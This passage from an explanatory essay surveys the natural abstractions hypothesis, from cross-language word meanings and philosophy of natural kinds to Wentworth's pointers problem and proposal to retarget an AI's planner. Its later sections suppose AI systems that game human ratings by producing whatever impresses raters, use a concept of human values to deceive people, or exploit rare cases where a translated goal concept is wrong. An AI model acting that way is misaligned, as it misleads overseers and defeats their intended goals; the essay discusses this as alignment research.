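Researchers can compare colour and bird categories using physical samples, but most words have no obvious samples. Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan (2020), in *Cultural influences on word meanings revealed through large-scale semantic alignment*, used text from Wikipedia to compare the words for 1,010 meanings in 41 languages. They treated two words as similar if people use them in similar contexts. For each word, they found the 100 most similar words, translated them, and measured how well the similarities matched in the other language. In English, for example, "beautiful" is similar to "colourful" and "delicate", but the French *beau* is less similar to their translations. A perfect match would score 1, but even two collections of English text averaged only 0.53.

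Words for numbers, time and close kin aligned best, scoring between 0.49 and 0.84. "Food" scored 0.42, "dog" 0.37, "sad" 0.32 and "water" 0.28, while "branch" and "feather" scored only 0.12. Words for concrete things did not align better than abstract words. Thompson and colleagues suggest that the best-aligned domains have a tight internal structure. A few distinctions, such as sex and generation, organise close kinship terms, and any two languages that count in tens relate "five" to "ten" in almost the same way. Counting in tens is a cultural invention, so agreement on number words need not come from a division in nature.

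The other domains vary in different ways:

- **Space.** Prepositions were among the least aligned words. Speakers of Guugu Yimithirr, an Australian language, use compass directions where English speakers would say "left" or "right".
- **Smell.** English speakers often name a smell by its source. Asifa Majid and Niclas Burenhult found in 2014 that speakers of Jahai, a language of the Malay Peninsula, name smells about as consistently as colours.
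- **Emotion.** "Impressed" is clearly positive in English, while its Italian equivalent *impressionato* is more negative.
- **Household objects.** Shown a picture of a clothes hanger, all Spanish speakers gave the same name, but only 33% of Italian speakers gave the most common Italian one. *Semantic categories of artifacts and animals reflect efficient coding* (2019) found that Dutch and French names for containers are nevertheless close to the best trade-off between simplicity and accuracy.

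Word meanings aligned better between two languages if the languages were more closely related, or if their speakers lived closer together or had similar cultures. Some of the agreement must therefore come from contact or shared ancestry, because if the world alone determined meanings, neighbouring societies would agree no more than distant ones. Cultural similarity, measured by 92 traits unrelated to language, remained a predictor after controls for geography and history. Societies with similar ways of obtaining food also had better alignment for words about food, animals and farming.

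However, the scores measure how people write about things, not which things a word covers. Two words for "dog" could apply to the same animals and still score low because people discuss dogs differently. For individual pairs of Dutch and English words, the scores correlated at only 0.33 with people's ratings of how similar the translations were. Studies also disagree about concrete words. *Local similarity and global variability characterize the semantic space of human languages* (2023) compared 35 languages and found that concrete meanings vary less than abstract ones, though both vary with distance and culture.

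Fu, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic similarity across languages reflects neurocognitive dimensions shaped by climate*, looked for a more universal structure beneath this variation. They described about 1,000 concepts in 53 languages by their closeness to 13 dimensions, such as colour, taste, touch, number and emotion, which they chose from research on the brain. The average correlation between two languages was about 0.56, compared with 0.40 when they used a word's relation to the whole vocabulary. Thirteen random groups of words rarely produced as high a correlation. Climate predicted some of the remaining differences even after controls for culture, language and distance. These results fit the view that people share a set of senses and interests and apply them to different surroundings, but they are weaker evidence about minds without taste or touch.

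### Basic-level categories and learning words

People can describe an animal as a poodle, a dog or a mammal, but usually call it a dog. In the 1970s the psychologist Eleanor Rosch and her colleagues named this preferred level of description the basic level. Members of a basic-level category have a lot in common and differ clearly from members of neighbouring categories. Folk names for living things have a similar level, the generic kind, which Wilson and Kemp describe as the smallest category into which people can place an organism without close examination.

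The preferred level varies between people, however. Rosch's American students preferred "tree" and "bird", whereas people who live closer to nature usually name the kind of tree or bird. Experience therefore influences which level people use most, even if the categories at each level stay the same.

Wentworth's argument about toddlers and apples implies that children have a short list of candidate concepts before they hear a word, so a few examples are enough to choose among them. Suppose a child hears "dog" used for a poodle, a terrier and a sheepdog, and the only candidates that fit are "dog" and "animal". The examples favour "dog" because, if a tenth of the animals the child sees are dogs, three animals chosen at random would all be dogs only once in a thousand times.

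Colour words are an exception. *Emergent color categorization in a neural network trained for object recognition* notes that children have difficulty learning them, which fits the evidence that colour categories depend partly on language. It also reports that infants who cannot yet speak pay more attention to colour changes that cross a category boundary. But Garside and colleagues note that the infants in such experiments were at least several months old and may already have learned from the people around them.

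Children's candidate word meanings must also include many concepts their own language does not name. Japanese has separate words for uncooked rice (*kome*) and cooked rice (*gohan*), and Stringer notes that speakers of Turkish "drink" cigarettes as well as water. Any child can learn any of these vocabularies, and an English speaker understands the difference between *kome* and *gohan* as soon as someone explains it. This supports the subclaim that people can easily learn useful concepts they lack, but only for concepts that other people already have.

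## Whether categories belong to the world or to the observer

People's agreement on categories is limited evidence about the world, because people share a biology. Philosophers have long asked whether good categories follow divisions that exist anyway, called joints in nature, or only the purposes of whoever draws them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008), a natural kind is a grouping that reflects the structure of the natural world rather than human interests. The metal zinc is a plausible example, while a group consisting of Trajan's Column, the number two and Julius Caesar is not. Chan and colleagues liken the convergence claim to the view that natural kinds exist, except that a natural abstraction can also be a human invention, such as the car.

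### The case for joints in nature

In 1954 the philosopher Nelson Goodman published a puzzle about prediction. Something is "grue" if people examine it before the year 2100 and find it green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. The two hypotheses predict different colours for emeralds first examined after that date. Someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would need a date to define "green", just as we need one to define "grue", which is why "grue" sounds contrived to us. Goodman answered that "green" is better entrenched, meaning that people have relied on it far more often in past predictions.

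That answer makes good categories a matter of habit, so it doesn't help two minds with different habits. Natural latents don't solve the puzzle either. "Green" and "grue" are the same latent over observations made before 2100. If the observations span that date, someone who expects green emeralds and someone who expects grue ones assign them different probabilities, so the translation theorem, which covers only agents whose predictions agree, doesn't apply.

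Quine took up the puzzle in his 1969 essay "Natural Kinds". He thought that predictions succeed when they concern things that are really similar, and two green emeralds are more alike than a green one and a blue one. But he found similarity hard to define. Any two things belong together to endlessly many sets, so counting shared properties works only if some sets don't count as properties. He argued that natural selection has given people an inborn sense of similarity that partly matches the world, and that science corrects it. For example, people feel strongly that things of the same colour are alike, but scientifically they have no deep similarity. He expected each mature science to replace resemblance with something more specific, as zoologists do when they ask how recently two animals shared an ancestor. *Notes on Quine's Natural Kinds* (1987), a text in the computer scientist John McCarthy's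 files, puts the problem among those that AI researchers must evade, but Wentworth's programme is an attempt to solve it.

David Lewis distinguished abundant properties from sparse ones. Any set of things corresponds to an abundant property, such as being either an emerald or a teapot, but only sparse properties make the things that share them alike. For Lewis, the most natural properties were basic physical ones such as mass and charge, and other properties were less natural the longer their definitions in terms of these. By that standard "tree" is barely natural, because its definition in terms of particles would be enormous. In Wentworth's theory, "tree" can be natural however long that definition is, because many parts of a tree carry the same information about it.

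Boyd (1991), in *Realism, Anti-Foundationalism and the Enthusiasm for Natural Kinds*, came closer to Wentworth's view. He defined many natural kinds as clusters of properties that tend to occur together because of some underlying mechanism. Species were his main example. Interbreeding spreads genes through a population, so its members resemble one another in anatomy, physiology and behaviour. Extreme departures rarely last. For instance, few people are taller than 2.5 metres, partly because the conditions that cause such growth usually bring serious illness and early death. A species needs no single property shared by all its members, and its boundaries are vague. Boyd thought this vagueness was a fact about nature, because new species arise through intermediate populations, which a sharp definition would hide.

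In Wentworth's terms, the species is roughly a redund, because one can infer it from any few of the properties. It is also roughly a mediator, to the extent that the properties vary independently within the species. Boyd's mechanisms explain why such a latent should exist. But the philosopher Carl Craver objected that people partly decide where one mechanism ends and another begins, so the categories still depend partly on convention.

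Boyd also thought that categories need to fit the world only to the extent that people use them to predict and explain. The definition of "gene" should therefore contain little convention, while that of "fish fork" should be almost entirely conventional. "Legally married in New York State" is a mixture, since consent has real psychological effects but the rules about which clergy may conduct a wedding are largely arbitrary. If Boyd was right, alien biologists should arrive at "gene" but not at "fish fork".

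Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, offered a test that doesn't depend on mechanisms. He printed pictures of 900 dots, with ten black dots followed by ten white ones along each row, and added varying amounts of random noise. Sending such a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits, but one can instead send the rule and a list of exceptions. If the noise has flipped 1% of the dots, the exceptions take about 70 bits, and if it has flipped 25%, about 730. At 50% they take the full 900 bits, so the rule saves nothing. For Dennett a pattern is real if it allows any description shorter than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone can find that description. Creatures with other senses or interests might therefore notice real patterns that people can't see.

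### Classifications that cut across each other

Dennett's test shows that a pattern is real, but not which of several real patterns to use. He imagined two acquaintances of a woman called Ella predicting her behaviour from different accounts of her beliefs and desires. Both predict well overall and dismiss their failures as noise. Their predictions conflict on some important occasions, but neither has the better record. Dennett concluded that the two patterns could be equally real, and that the choice between them would depend on the observer's practical needs.

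John Dupré's promiscuous realism makes a similar claim about classification in general. Florists and gardeners call many plants lilies, including calla lilies and canna lilies, that botanists place outside the genus *Lilium*. Biologists also define species in several ways, which divide the same organisms differently. Dupré held that there are countless such classifications and that several can be equally legitimate. He denied that natural kinds form a single hierarchy with sharp divisions, but he still considered himself a realist because the members of each group share real properties.

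Goodman's position was close to this. *Natural Kinds* (Hacking, 2007) describes it as the view that, in general, one can say only that some kinds are relevant for particular purposes. Hacking added that facts about nature can make a class relevant. A biologist may want to classify organisms by form and function or by evolutionary history, and both are real features of organisms. The folk names for birds discussed earlier followed appearance more closely than ancestry, but they weren't arbitrary.

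The convergence claim doesn't require the essences, sharp boundaries or single hierarchy of the traditional theory of natural kinds. But it conflicts with conventionalism, the view that botanists' categories are no more privileged than cooks'. It also requires more than Dennett and Dupré offered, because if countless classifications were equally good, two minds could each choose a real one and share no concepts. Chan and colleagues mean to rule this out with their subclaims that learners draw on one small pool of information and that the abstractions in it are roughly discrete. A few cross-cutting classifications are compatible with convergence, because a florist and a botanist can learn each other's.

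How many good classifications exist, and whether there are gaps between them, matters more than whether they are real. John Locke argued in the 17th century that genuine species would have gaps between them, and that observation showed only smooth gradations. He was wrong about chemistry, since chlorine atoms have 17 protons, argon atoms have 18, and no atom lies in between. The evidence for colours and for populations splitting into new species is closer to what he described.

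### Systems with different goals

In *Abstractions are not Natural* (2024), Alfred Harwood argued that systems share abstractions almost entirely because the systems are alike. He gave the examples of a system with a black-and-white camera, which won't form the concept "blue", a Sentinel Islander who has never come across a laptop and so has no concept of one, and a tarantula, whose brain can't form the concept "Bulgaria". Harwood expected defenders of the hypothesis to dismiss these cases, so he also described two systems that differ only in their goals.

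Two systems, A and B, play a game on a six-by-six grid of pixels, each black or white. A player moves a cursor and can flip the pixel under it. System A scores a point for every black pixel in the top half and every white pixel in the bottom half. System B scores a point for every white pixel on the outer rim and every black pixel in the central four-by-four square. After each round the board resets at random. With enough memory, either system could store a separate instruction for every pixel. If both must use short programs, Harwood expected A to divide the board into top and bottom, and B to divide it into rim and centre. These divisions share no information. Eight of the 18 pixels in each half belong to the central square, so knowing a pixel's half doesn't help to predict whether it is on the rim.

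Harwood considered several ways to save the hypothesis:

- Its defenders could require similar senses, surroundings, constraints and goals, but this comes close to the trivial claim that identical systems have identical abstractions.
- They could claim only that some natural abstractions exist. Harwood then wanted to see one that survives every change of senses, constraints and goals.
- They could put numbers on "similar". Alex Altair had suggested to him that small changes in goals might barely change a system's abstractions, and that large changes in abstractions might require exponentially different goals.
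- They could claim that the world has an objective set of abstractions without claiming that minds converge on it. General relativity may be the right way to think about gravity, though many intelligent agents will never need it.

Wentworth replied in the comments that systems do need mostly the same environment, but not similar senses. People can't see infrared, ultraviolet or radio waves, yet all three became useful concepts as human capabilities grew. He said the systems' goals and constraints needn't be similar either, as long as they reward fairly general capabilities and the systems acquire those capabilities. Narrower or weaker agents use only some of the natural abstractions, and they are more likely to use the same ones if their goals are similar.

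Harwood asked whether this would apply even to an agent that cared only about the exact positions of particular atoms. Wentworth thought it would. Such an agent could simulate the world at the quantum level, but that might take exponentially more computing power. It could also use concepts that don't fit the world, but it would then make mistakes. He wrote that reasoning that is both correct and computationally efficient uses natural abstractions.

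The pixel game is a weak counterexample to this position. If the board resets to independent random pixels, no part of it gives information about any other, so the only natural latent over the pixels is a constant. The halves and the rim come from the scoring rules. Another commenter pointed out that if both systems played on the same board, A would have to learn B's division to predict what B would do.

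Wentworth's reply, however, gives no firm prediction about which abstractions a narrow agent uses. It also needs a definition of "general-purpose" that doesn't mention natural abstractions, because otherwise a defender could dismiss any system that fails to converge as not general enough. Harwood illustrates the difficulty with honeybees, which dance to indicate where flowers are. People have learned to read the dance, but only after years of study by researchers who wanted to understand bees. This is evidence for the subclaim of general learnability, that people can learn a foreign abstraction, but not that they would have come to use it anyway.

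### Systems that need different answers

Two agents can also differ in what they need to know about the same object. Suppose one agent bets on whether a die lands on an odd or an even number, and another on whether it lands low (1 to 3) or high (4 to 6). Each needs one bit. Two of the three low numbers are odd, but only one of the high numbers is, so each agent's bit provides about 0.08 bits of information about the other's. Their summaries are almost unrelated, though neither agent has made a mistake.

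A defender can reply that both agents track part of the same natural summary, the face of the die. The face is a natural latent over two clear photographs of the die after it lands. It contains 2.58 bits, and each agent keeps one bit. This fits Chan and colleagues' subclaim that learners may use different subsets of the shared pool.

On its own, this reply is too permissive. There are 31 ways to sort six faces into two groups, and each is a function of the face, so an agent that sorted 1, 4 and 6 from the rest would also count as tracking part of the natural summary. Chan and colleagues warn that not every function of redundant information is a natural abstraction. The reply supports convergence only if learners have some reason to represent the face itself.

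An agent that needs to know whether a die roll is odd, whether it is high and whether it is a multiple of three might as well record the face, because each face gives a different combination of answers. The same argument, that a learner with many tasks has fewer representations to choose from, appears in Wentworth's work and in the platonic representation hypothesis. It doesn't apply to an agent that only bets on odd or even. The student network that named birds without keeping their attributes readable is a real example of such an agent.

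### Readers with limited computing power

The natural latent theorems ignore how much computation it takes to extract information, as the earlier examples of a scrambled string and an encrypted record illustrate. Chan and colleagues give the example of a one-way permutation, a function that is easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse. They argue that when people say two minds have the same abstractions, they mean that translating between them is fairly easy, and that this claim can't be expressed in information theory alone. Wentworth agreed that this was a gap and said he expected to work mainly on it in the near future.

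One remedy is to measure only the information that a given reader can use. In 2020 Yilun Xu and colleagues proposed such a measure. Let V be the set of predictors that the reader is able to run, and let H_V(Y) be the smallest average error, in bits, that any of them achieves on a target Y without seeing any data. H_V(Y|X) is the smallest error once they see X. The usable information is the difference:

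I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X).

If V contains every possible predictor, this equals the ordinary mutual information. Let X be a random string of 128 bits and Y its output under a one-way permutation that hides its input well. The mutual information is 128 bits in both directions. The usable information from X to Y is also 128 bits, because the permutation is easy to compute, but from Y to X it is close to zero. Computation can also create usable information, as decrypting a message does.

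The translation theorem doesn't carry over directly, because its proof divides mutual information into parts that add up, and usable information doesn't generally add up in this way. No such theorem could hold for every possible Bob, because he might store everything he knows about a gas in encrypted form. A bounded version would have to assume something about how Bob learns. A learner that often needs the temperature has a reason not to encrypt it, since it would have to decrypt it every time. But a temperature that is easy for Bob to read might still be hard for Alice to read. The successful translation between text models described earlier suggests that the problem is often manageable in practice, at least among networks that learned from human writing.

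Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, argued in a review of Chan and colleagues' work that the programme needs more learning theory. If all minds are supposed to learn the same abstractions, she reasoned, researchers must study which abstractions a mind can learn at all with limited data and computing power. She sketched a possible theorem about two agents in the same universe with access to similar information, each of which forms more detailed beliefs as its resources grow. However detailed one agent's beliefs become, the other should eventually reach a stage at which its beliefs, after finitely many observations, are at least as detailed and describe the same world.

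Kosoy noted that this would still not be enough, because two agents can believe in the same world and describe it in completely different ways. She suggested comparing the structure of their descriptions as well. Agents probably have to build their beliefs from reusable parts to learn efficiently, and this may limit how different the descriptions can be. She thought Wentworth's diagrams of variables and arrows were a plausible candidate for the common language, but probably not quite the right one. The whole proposal is a conjecture.

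### What could count against the hypothesis

In his conversations, Harwood noticed that people agreed when he pointed out that many systems don't share abstractions, but moved on to another part of the hypothesis instead of treating this as evidence against it. He asked the commenters what would count as strong evidence against the hypothesis, and their answers showed that they were defending different claims.

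| Claim | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| Some abstractions are natural | Hardly any, since one good example, such as counting, is enough to establish it |
| Shared surroundings explain more of the agreement between minds than similarities between the minds do | Similar learners in different worlds agree more than different learners in the same world |
| Capable general-purpose learners in the same world use the same abstractions | Such learners with different goals or constraints use different ones |
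| Natural abstractions form a discrete set | Learners use a continuum of intermediate concepts |

The claim that some abstractions are natural is safe but implies little about AI systems or other unfamiliar minds. Wentworth accepted that the hypothesis predicts convergence among systems with different goals and constraints, provided they are capable and general enough, and he called a lack of such convergence one of the most standard ways to falsify it. One commenter took the milder view that the hypothesis is true under some assumptions and the open question is how restrictive they are. On that view, a single failure to converge would narrow the hypothesis without refuting it.

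Discreteness is easier to test, because researchers can look for intermediate concepts even in weak learners. But a defender of the hypothesis can always reply that a particular concept was never natural, as with colour, a continuous range that languages divide in different places. To rule out this reply, researchers would have to determine an environment's natural abstractions before they look at what learners do with it. The theory of natural latents provides a way to do this, but so far only in principle.

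Even then, checking that a learner has the relevant information wouldn't be enough, because the translation theorem guarantees this for any learner that meets its assumptions, whether or not the learner's concepts resemble anyone else's. A more informative measure is how much data and computing power an outsider needs to read the concept from the learner's internal activity. If this took as much effort as learning the concept directly from the world, the outsider and the learner would not share the concept in any useful sense, however much information they had in common.

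## Specifying an AI's goals through the concepts it has learned

Shared concepts would matter most when someone specifies an AI system's goals. People care about forests, families and music, which are latents in their models of the world. They valued forests long before anyone knew about atoms, so their goals can't be defined in terms of atoms. For an AI to pursue such a goal, something in its model has to correspond to the person's latent.

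### The pointers problem

Wentworth described this difficulty in *The Pointers Problem* (2020). He borrowed the name from earlier posts by Abram Demski, and it fits because from the inside a latent feels like a pointer to a real thing. Let Λ stand for a person's latents and u(Λ) for how much the person values a given state of them. The person then prefers the action a with the highest

E[u(Λ) | do(a)],

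the average value to expect after taking that action. The average is defined only within the person's model, because Λ is a variable in that model. An AI that adopts the person's model also adopts its mistakes. If it uses its own model, Λ has no meaning until someone specifies what it corresponds to there.

Some latents correspond to nothing in the world. A person may want ghosts to be happy, but if there are no ghosts, no plan can achieve this. Other latents, such as "tree", refer to a pattern that even a very different mind could recognise, since examining one tree provides information about others. Specifying an AI's goals through latents would require determining whether each latent corresponds to anything, and to what.

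Asking people what they prefer doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose an AI shows someone pictures from several possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. The person ranks a world low if the pictures include news reports of mass graves, but misses the killings in worlds where the news doesn't cover them. The AI may conclude that people want mass killings to stay out of the news. Asking the person to rank the AI's actions instead works only if they can foresee the effects, and some actions may not fit into their model of the world, as genetic engineering would not have fitted into a medieval person's. Watching people's behaviour isn't enough either, because their choices can't show how much they care about people whose lives they will never affect.

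### Retargeting the search

Wentworth's proposed solution, in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), makes two assumptions. The AI must have learned a concept that matches the intended goal, which is where the natural abstractions hypothesis comes in. It must also contain a general-purpose search process, a planner that can look for ways to reach whatever goal it is given. Researchers would then proceed as follows:

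1. Find the AI's internal concept for the intended goal, and check that it matches the human one.
2. Find the planner.
3. Rewire the planner, or set its input, so that the concept becomes its target.

Specifying a goal this way is attractive because it would eliminate the inner alignment problem, the risk that training produces a system with a different goal from the one its developers trained it for. Researchers would set the goal directly, but they would still have to choose a good one, which is the outer alignment problem.

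Wentworth thought the first step would probably be more like writing a description in the AI's own concepts than looking up a concept. He expected that researchers would have to repeat the procedure during training, to reset the system's goal before it became dangerous. He also didn't think the method was robust enough to try on a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be fatal.

### Protecting a forest

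Suppose a woman wants an AI to protect a forest. Divide the forest into small plots like the squares of a chessboard, and let X1 be the state of the black squares and X2 the state of the white ones. Whether the forest is intact is roughly a redund, because either set is enough to tell. Suppose its redundancy error is 0.02 bits for each set, and the AI's latents mediate between the two sets to within 0.01 bits. If the woman and the AI also make the same predictions about the plots, the translation theorem implies that the uncertainty about her latent, given the AI's latents, is at most 0.01 + 2 × 0.02 = 0.05 bits. Since her latent is the answer to a yes-or-no question, an ideal reader of the AI's latents would be wrong about it at most 2.5% of the time.

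This guarantee applies to parts of the forest, not to pictures of it, so an AI that aimed at the translated latent would have no reason to produce reassuring photographs. The woman also doesn't need to know how the AI's model works.

However, the theorem doesn't provide a practical way to compute the translation or locate it in a network. It doesn't cover anything found in only a few plots, such as a rare orchid, unless she defines another latent over other observables. It also doesn't determine whether the forest would still be the same forest if it were felled and replanted with the same species. Her own concept may not settle this either, because she never had to consider it.

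### Near-identical concepts

The replanted forest illustrates an objection that Charlie Steiner, an alignment researcher, raised in *Take 4* (2022). Steiner argued that there may be too many natural concepts, whereas most people worry that the one they want the AI to use is not natural. People describe the same subject in several vocabularies, each with its own concepts, and if one of these concepts is natural, the others probably are too. The concepts may even form a continuum. Steiner was writing about human values, but the same applies to forests. A forester may think of a forest as a stock of timber, an ecologist as a community of species and a mapmaker as an area with tree cover. All three concepts fit the existing forest, but an AI that replaced it with a fast-growing plantation would preserve the tree cover and destroy the community of species.

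Steiner concluded that the structure of the world would supply most, but not almost all, of what is needed to specify a goal. People would still have to choose their examples carefully and judge the results by high standards.

*Contra Steiner on Too Many Natural Abstractions* replies that some abstractions are more natural than others. In this view, a concept is more natural the more strongly efficient learning algorithms favour it, and the most natural version is a minimal one that contains what all the variants share. A commenter objected that the AI would then learn a different concept from the one people wanted. The forest example supports this objection, since the three concepts may share little more than trees on a certain piece of land, which a plantation also has.

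A more promising reply, in a comment on Steiner's post, is to choose a narrower goal. The AI might only need to carry out one technical task, understand what counts as an unwanted side effect, and shut down safely afterwards. This needs fewer concepts, but "side effect" could also have several near-identical versions. *The Pointer Resolution Problem* (2024) adds that the AI may have only a very fuzzy concept of what people care about.

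### When a planner looks for the exceptions

A concept that matches in ordinary circumstances can fail when a planner optimizes for it. Suppose the AI compares 1,000 plans for the forest, and for 25 of them its translated latent wrongly indicates that the forest will stay intact. If the AI chose a plan at random, it would be misled 2.5% of the time. But if letting the forest die is cheaper than caring for it, the 25 faulty plans may get the highest scores, and the AI will choose one of them every time. The theorem doesn't prevent this because its limit is an average over the situations that the two agents expect, and a planner picks the highest-scoring plan even if it leads to a rare or unexpected situation.

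The AI's model may also change as it learns. Wentworth wanted the system to be competent enough to handle these changes, because its target might otherwise break down. That competence could help the AI identify the forest in a new model, but it would also make the AI better at finding the exceptions.

### Whether there is a planner to retarget

In the comments on the retargeting post, a critic doubted that the AI systems people should worry about will contain a general-purpose planner. A system that can perform 10¹⁵ operations might compare ten plans or a million, but not 10¹⁰⁰, so it would depend mainly on the process that generates those plans. That process may be full of shortcuts that suit only the original goal. Another critic gave the example of the chess program Stockfish, which uses search but relies on specialised knowledge about winning. Much of that knowledge, such as its endgame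 tables, would be useless if its goal were changed to having as many pawns as possible.

Wentworth replied that a system can generate shortcuts automatically for any goal. In a maze, for example, ignoring the walls gives the straight-line distance between any two points, which helps to guide a search from one to the other. He also pointed to the variety of tasks one person can take on. Within a couple of years, an acquaintance of his had found housing for 13 people at two days' notice, written public explanations of funding decisions and arranged for books to reach other countries by Christmas. The first critic eventually accepted that an AI could have such a planner, but still expected most systems to depend mainly on skills tuned to their training.

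The dispute resumed under Wentworth's annual update of December 2025. One commenter argued that values are spread messily across a mind, so giving an existing mind a precise new goal would be about as hard as writing a new mind from scratch. They thought that even editing a person's brain to interest them in a maths problem for ten minutes might take centuries of neuroscience and philosophy. Someone replied that people can imagine having quite different goals and still make plans nearly as good as their own, which suggests that planning is separate from goals, at least over short periods. The first commenter then became somewhat more optimistic about retargeting a mind towards well-defined research problems, but still thought it would be very difficult.

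*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) examined planning in Qwen-3 language models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. It distinguishes forward planning, in which a representation of a later word causes the model to write that word, from backward planning, in which the representation also shapes the words that come before it. Choosing between "a" and "an" requires a model to anticipate the word that follows, and only the 14-billion-parameter model did this reliably. When writing rhyming couplets, the models planned forward but hardly ever backward. Planning therefore grows with size, at least in this family, but a model that can anticipate a word is still far from having a planner that could accept any goal. The models were also small by the standards of 2026, so the experiment is weak evidence about the strongest systems.

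Researchers can already influence models by making their internal concepts more or less active, as in the earlier examples of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a model's awareness of being tested. But strengthening a model's concept of a forest might just make it write about forests, whereas retargeting would make it choose plans based on their effects on the actual forest.

Today's models are easy to retarget in a looser sense, since a user can give one a new goal in a sentence. The commenter who defended retargeting noted that current alignment methods work somewhat like a role-play that never ends. But instructions don't solve the pointers problem, because the meaning of an instruction like "protect the forest" still depends on how the model interprets it.

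### Whether concepts are the bottleneck

Steve Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, has argued that research on natural abstractions doesn't address the most important obstacles to alignment. Several obstacles would remain even if the AI and the woman had the same concept of a forest. An AI may be capable of causing harm early in its training, before it has learned the concept. An inventive AI will consider plans unlike anything in its experience, and the concept may not clearly apply to them. Researchers also find it harder to identify an AI's own intentions than its concepts of outside things. They can show it forests and record which parts of the network respond, but they have no comparable way to show it its own intentions.

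Wentworth's answer is that natural abstraction is a "robust bottleneck", as he called it in *The Plan* (2023). He meant that it is an obstacle under many different alignment plans, so work on it should be useful whichever plan people follow. Both positions may be right, since a problem can block many plans without being the hardest part of any of them.

### Whether the research is worth pursuing

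Chan and colleagues identified four reasons for studying natural abstractions, and found some more convincing than others:

- **Strategy.** If AI systems share people's concepts by default, researchers can concentrate on directing AI towards the right ones. If not, they may need to teach AI human concepts. Chan and colleagues agreed that the answer matters, but doubted that Wentworth's theory was the best way to find it.
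- **The foundations of agency.** A theory of goals needs an account of what goals are about. Chan and colleagues found this plausible, but noted that people do a great deal of useful probability theory without measure theory, its formal foundation. Wentworth replied that people see the need for a theory of abstraction mainly by trying and failing to solve these problems without one.
- **Faster research.** Alignment researchers lack robust definitions of terms such as "agency" and "modularity". A theory of good concepts could provide a way to check proposed definitions, much as proofs provide a way to check theorems. Chan and colleagues thought success unlikely, partly because these terms are more like mathematical concepts than like "tree".
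- **Interpretability.** A theory of abstractions could guide the search for concepts inside networks, though Chan and colleagues, as noted earlier, saw no crucial gap for it to fill.

In a later review, one of the 2023 critique's three authors wrote that people discuss natural abstractions much less than they did in 2023. The author suggested that Wentworth was writing less about the subject and no longer mentored newcomers at MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers. Other approaches had also attracted attention, such as tests of dangerous abilities and methods for using AI systems safely even if they can't be trusted. Many people might also have quietly become pessimistic, but the author was unsure. The author thought the decline in discussion had limited the critique's usefulness. A fall in attention is weak evidence about the theory itself, especially when some of it comes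 from changes in who teaches new researchers.

The pace of the work is a more direct concern. In 2024 Wentworth and Lorell estimated that they would need to be three to four times as productive to feel roughly on track. A commenter on the 2025 update, who had not followed the recent work closely, thought they were trying to leap from a few examples to a general theory, and should instead study particular words in detail and generalise slowly. Another thought human minds need so many different structures to form concepts that looking for a formula for good concepts is like looking for a formula for a strong economy. Lorell's August 2026 proof answered an important question about natural latents, but it does little to address the commenters' objections, which concern the theory's scope.

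In *The Plan* (2025), Wentworth considers natural latents a major foothold, and arguably the only rigorous one so far, but says his main focus has moved to finding the next one. The theory helps identify which information a high-level description should contain, but is much less help in working out how to represent it. It also does not explain how to derive high-level laws, such as those of gases or electric circuits, from low-level ones, or how to generate realistic details of a small region from its summary.

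Wentworth and Lorell are also working from the other direction, studying how patterns in data become patterns inside a trained network. They hope to learn how networks represent the world's structure without first knowing what that structure is, and then to read it from the networks. Wentworth thinks singular learning theory, a mathematical account of learning in models such as neural networks, will probably be a foundation for this work. A commenter objected that the basic version of the theory describes an idealised learner that considers every possible setting of the network, whereas real networks improve in small steps. If a solution has 1,000 parts that are useless until all are in place, they estimated, the time needed to find it is exponential in 1,000, but if the network can learn it in useful pieces of at most 50 parts, the time is exponential only in 50. Which concepts a network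 acquires may therefore depend on whether it can reach them step by step, as well as on how well they describe the world.

Wentworth calls this second line of work wide open. The overall plan still ends with retargeting the search. He expects human understanding to remain the main limit even if AI systems do part of the research, because people will have to tell real progress from plausible nonsense.

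## Whether human values and corrigibility are natural abstractions

Some researchers hope that an AI could learn what people value in general, or at least learn to accept correction from them (corrigibility). Both hopes depend partly on whether learners tend to find the concepts of human values and corrigibility. But an AI could have a concept without acting on it, just as two chess players may share every concept of the game while each tries to defeat the other. An AI could even use a good concept of human values to deceive people, because it would know what they want to see.

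### Human values

Wentworth set out an optimistic case in *Alignment By Default*. A simulation of every molecule in a person would contain everything about that person's values, but they would be very hard to find. Trees would be similarly hard to find in a molecular simulation of a forest. Yet neural networks that learn only to predict often represent trees simply, for example as the activity of one neuron or as one direction. Wentworth argues that this is because such networks, unlike a molecular simulation, have to rely on natural abstractions.

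Wentworth argued that human values could be a natural abstraction even if they are a jumble of drives that happened to help people's ancestors reproduce, since a tree is a complicated jumble too and "tree" is still a natural abstraction. He expected "human" to be one as well, and thought that people have values in roughly the way trees have branching patterns. He estimated a 70% chance that a broad class of predictive systems would end up with a simple representation of human values. He later explained that this estimate was mainly about the things people care about, and raised it to at least 85%. He was less certain that values are a natural abstraction in their own right.

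Wentworth gave only a 10% to 20% chance that a system with such a representation would then act on it. If people train the network further on their ratings of its behaviour, the ratings will reflect their values imperfectly, but a network with a simple concept of those values could still score well by using it. The ratings must be accurate enough to make the concept useful, yet too noisy for the network to learn how the raters actually decide, because it could then score better by producing whatever impresses them. He thought that perhaps no ratings would meet both conditions. He gave the whole path about a 10% chance of working in the short term, and half that in the long term.

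Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, has long argued that human values are fragile. A powerful system that pursued a slightly wrong version of them could, like the planner in the forest example, settle on the cases where the two differ, and the result could be almost worthless to people. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) accepts this for long-term goals that a system pursues extremely hard, but notes that nobody has worked the argument out rigorously and that it also seems to predict disastrous disagreement between people whose values differ slightly.

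The argument that good predictors need a concept of human values also leaves open which concept they would learn. To predict people, a system needs to know what they choose, what they approve of and what they say they want. What they would want after long reflection is much less useful for prediction, because few people reflect that far. A system could therefore represent the first three clearly and the last only vaguely, though its designers may care most about the last. Steiner's worry about near-identical concepts applies especially here.

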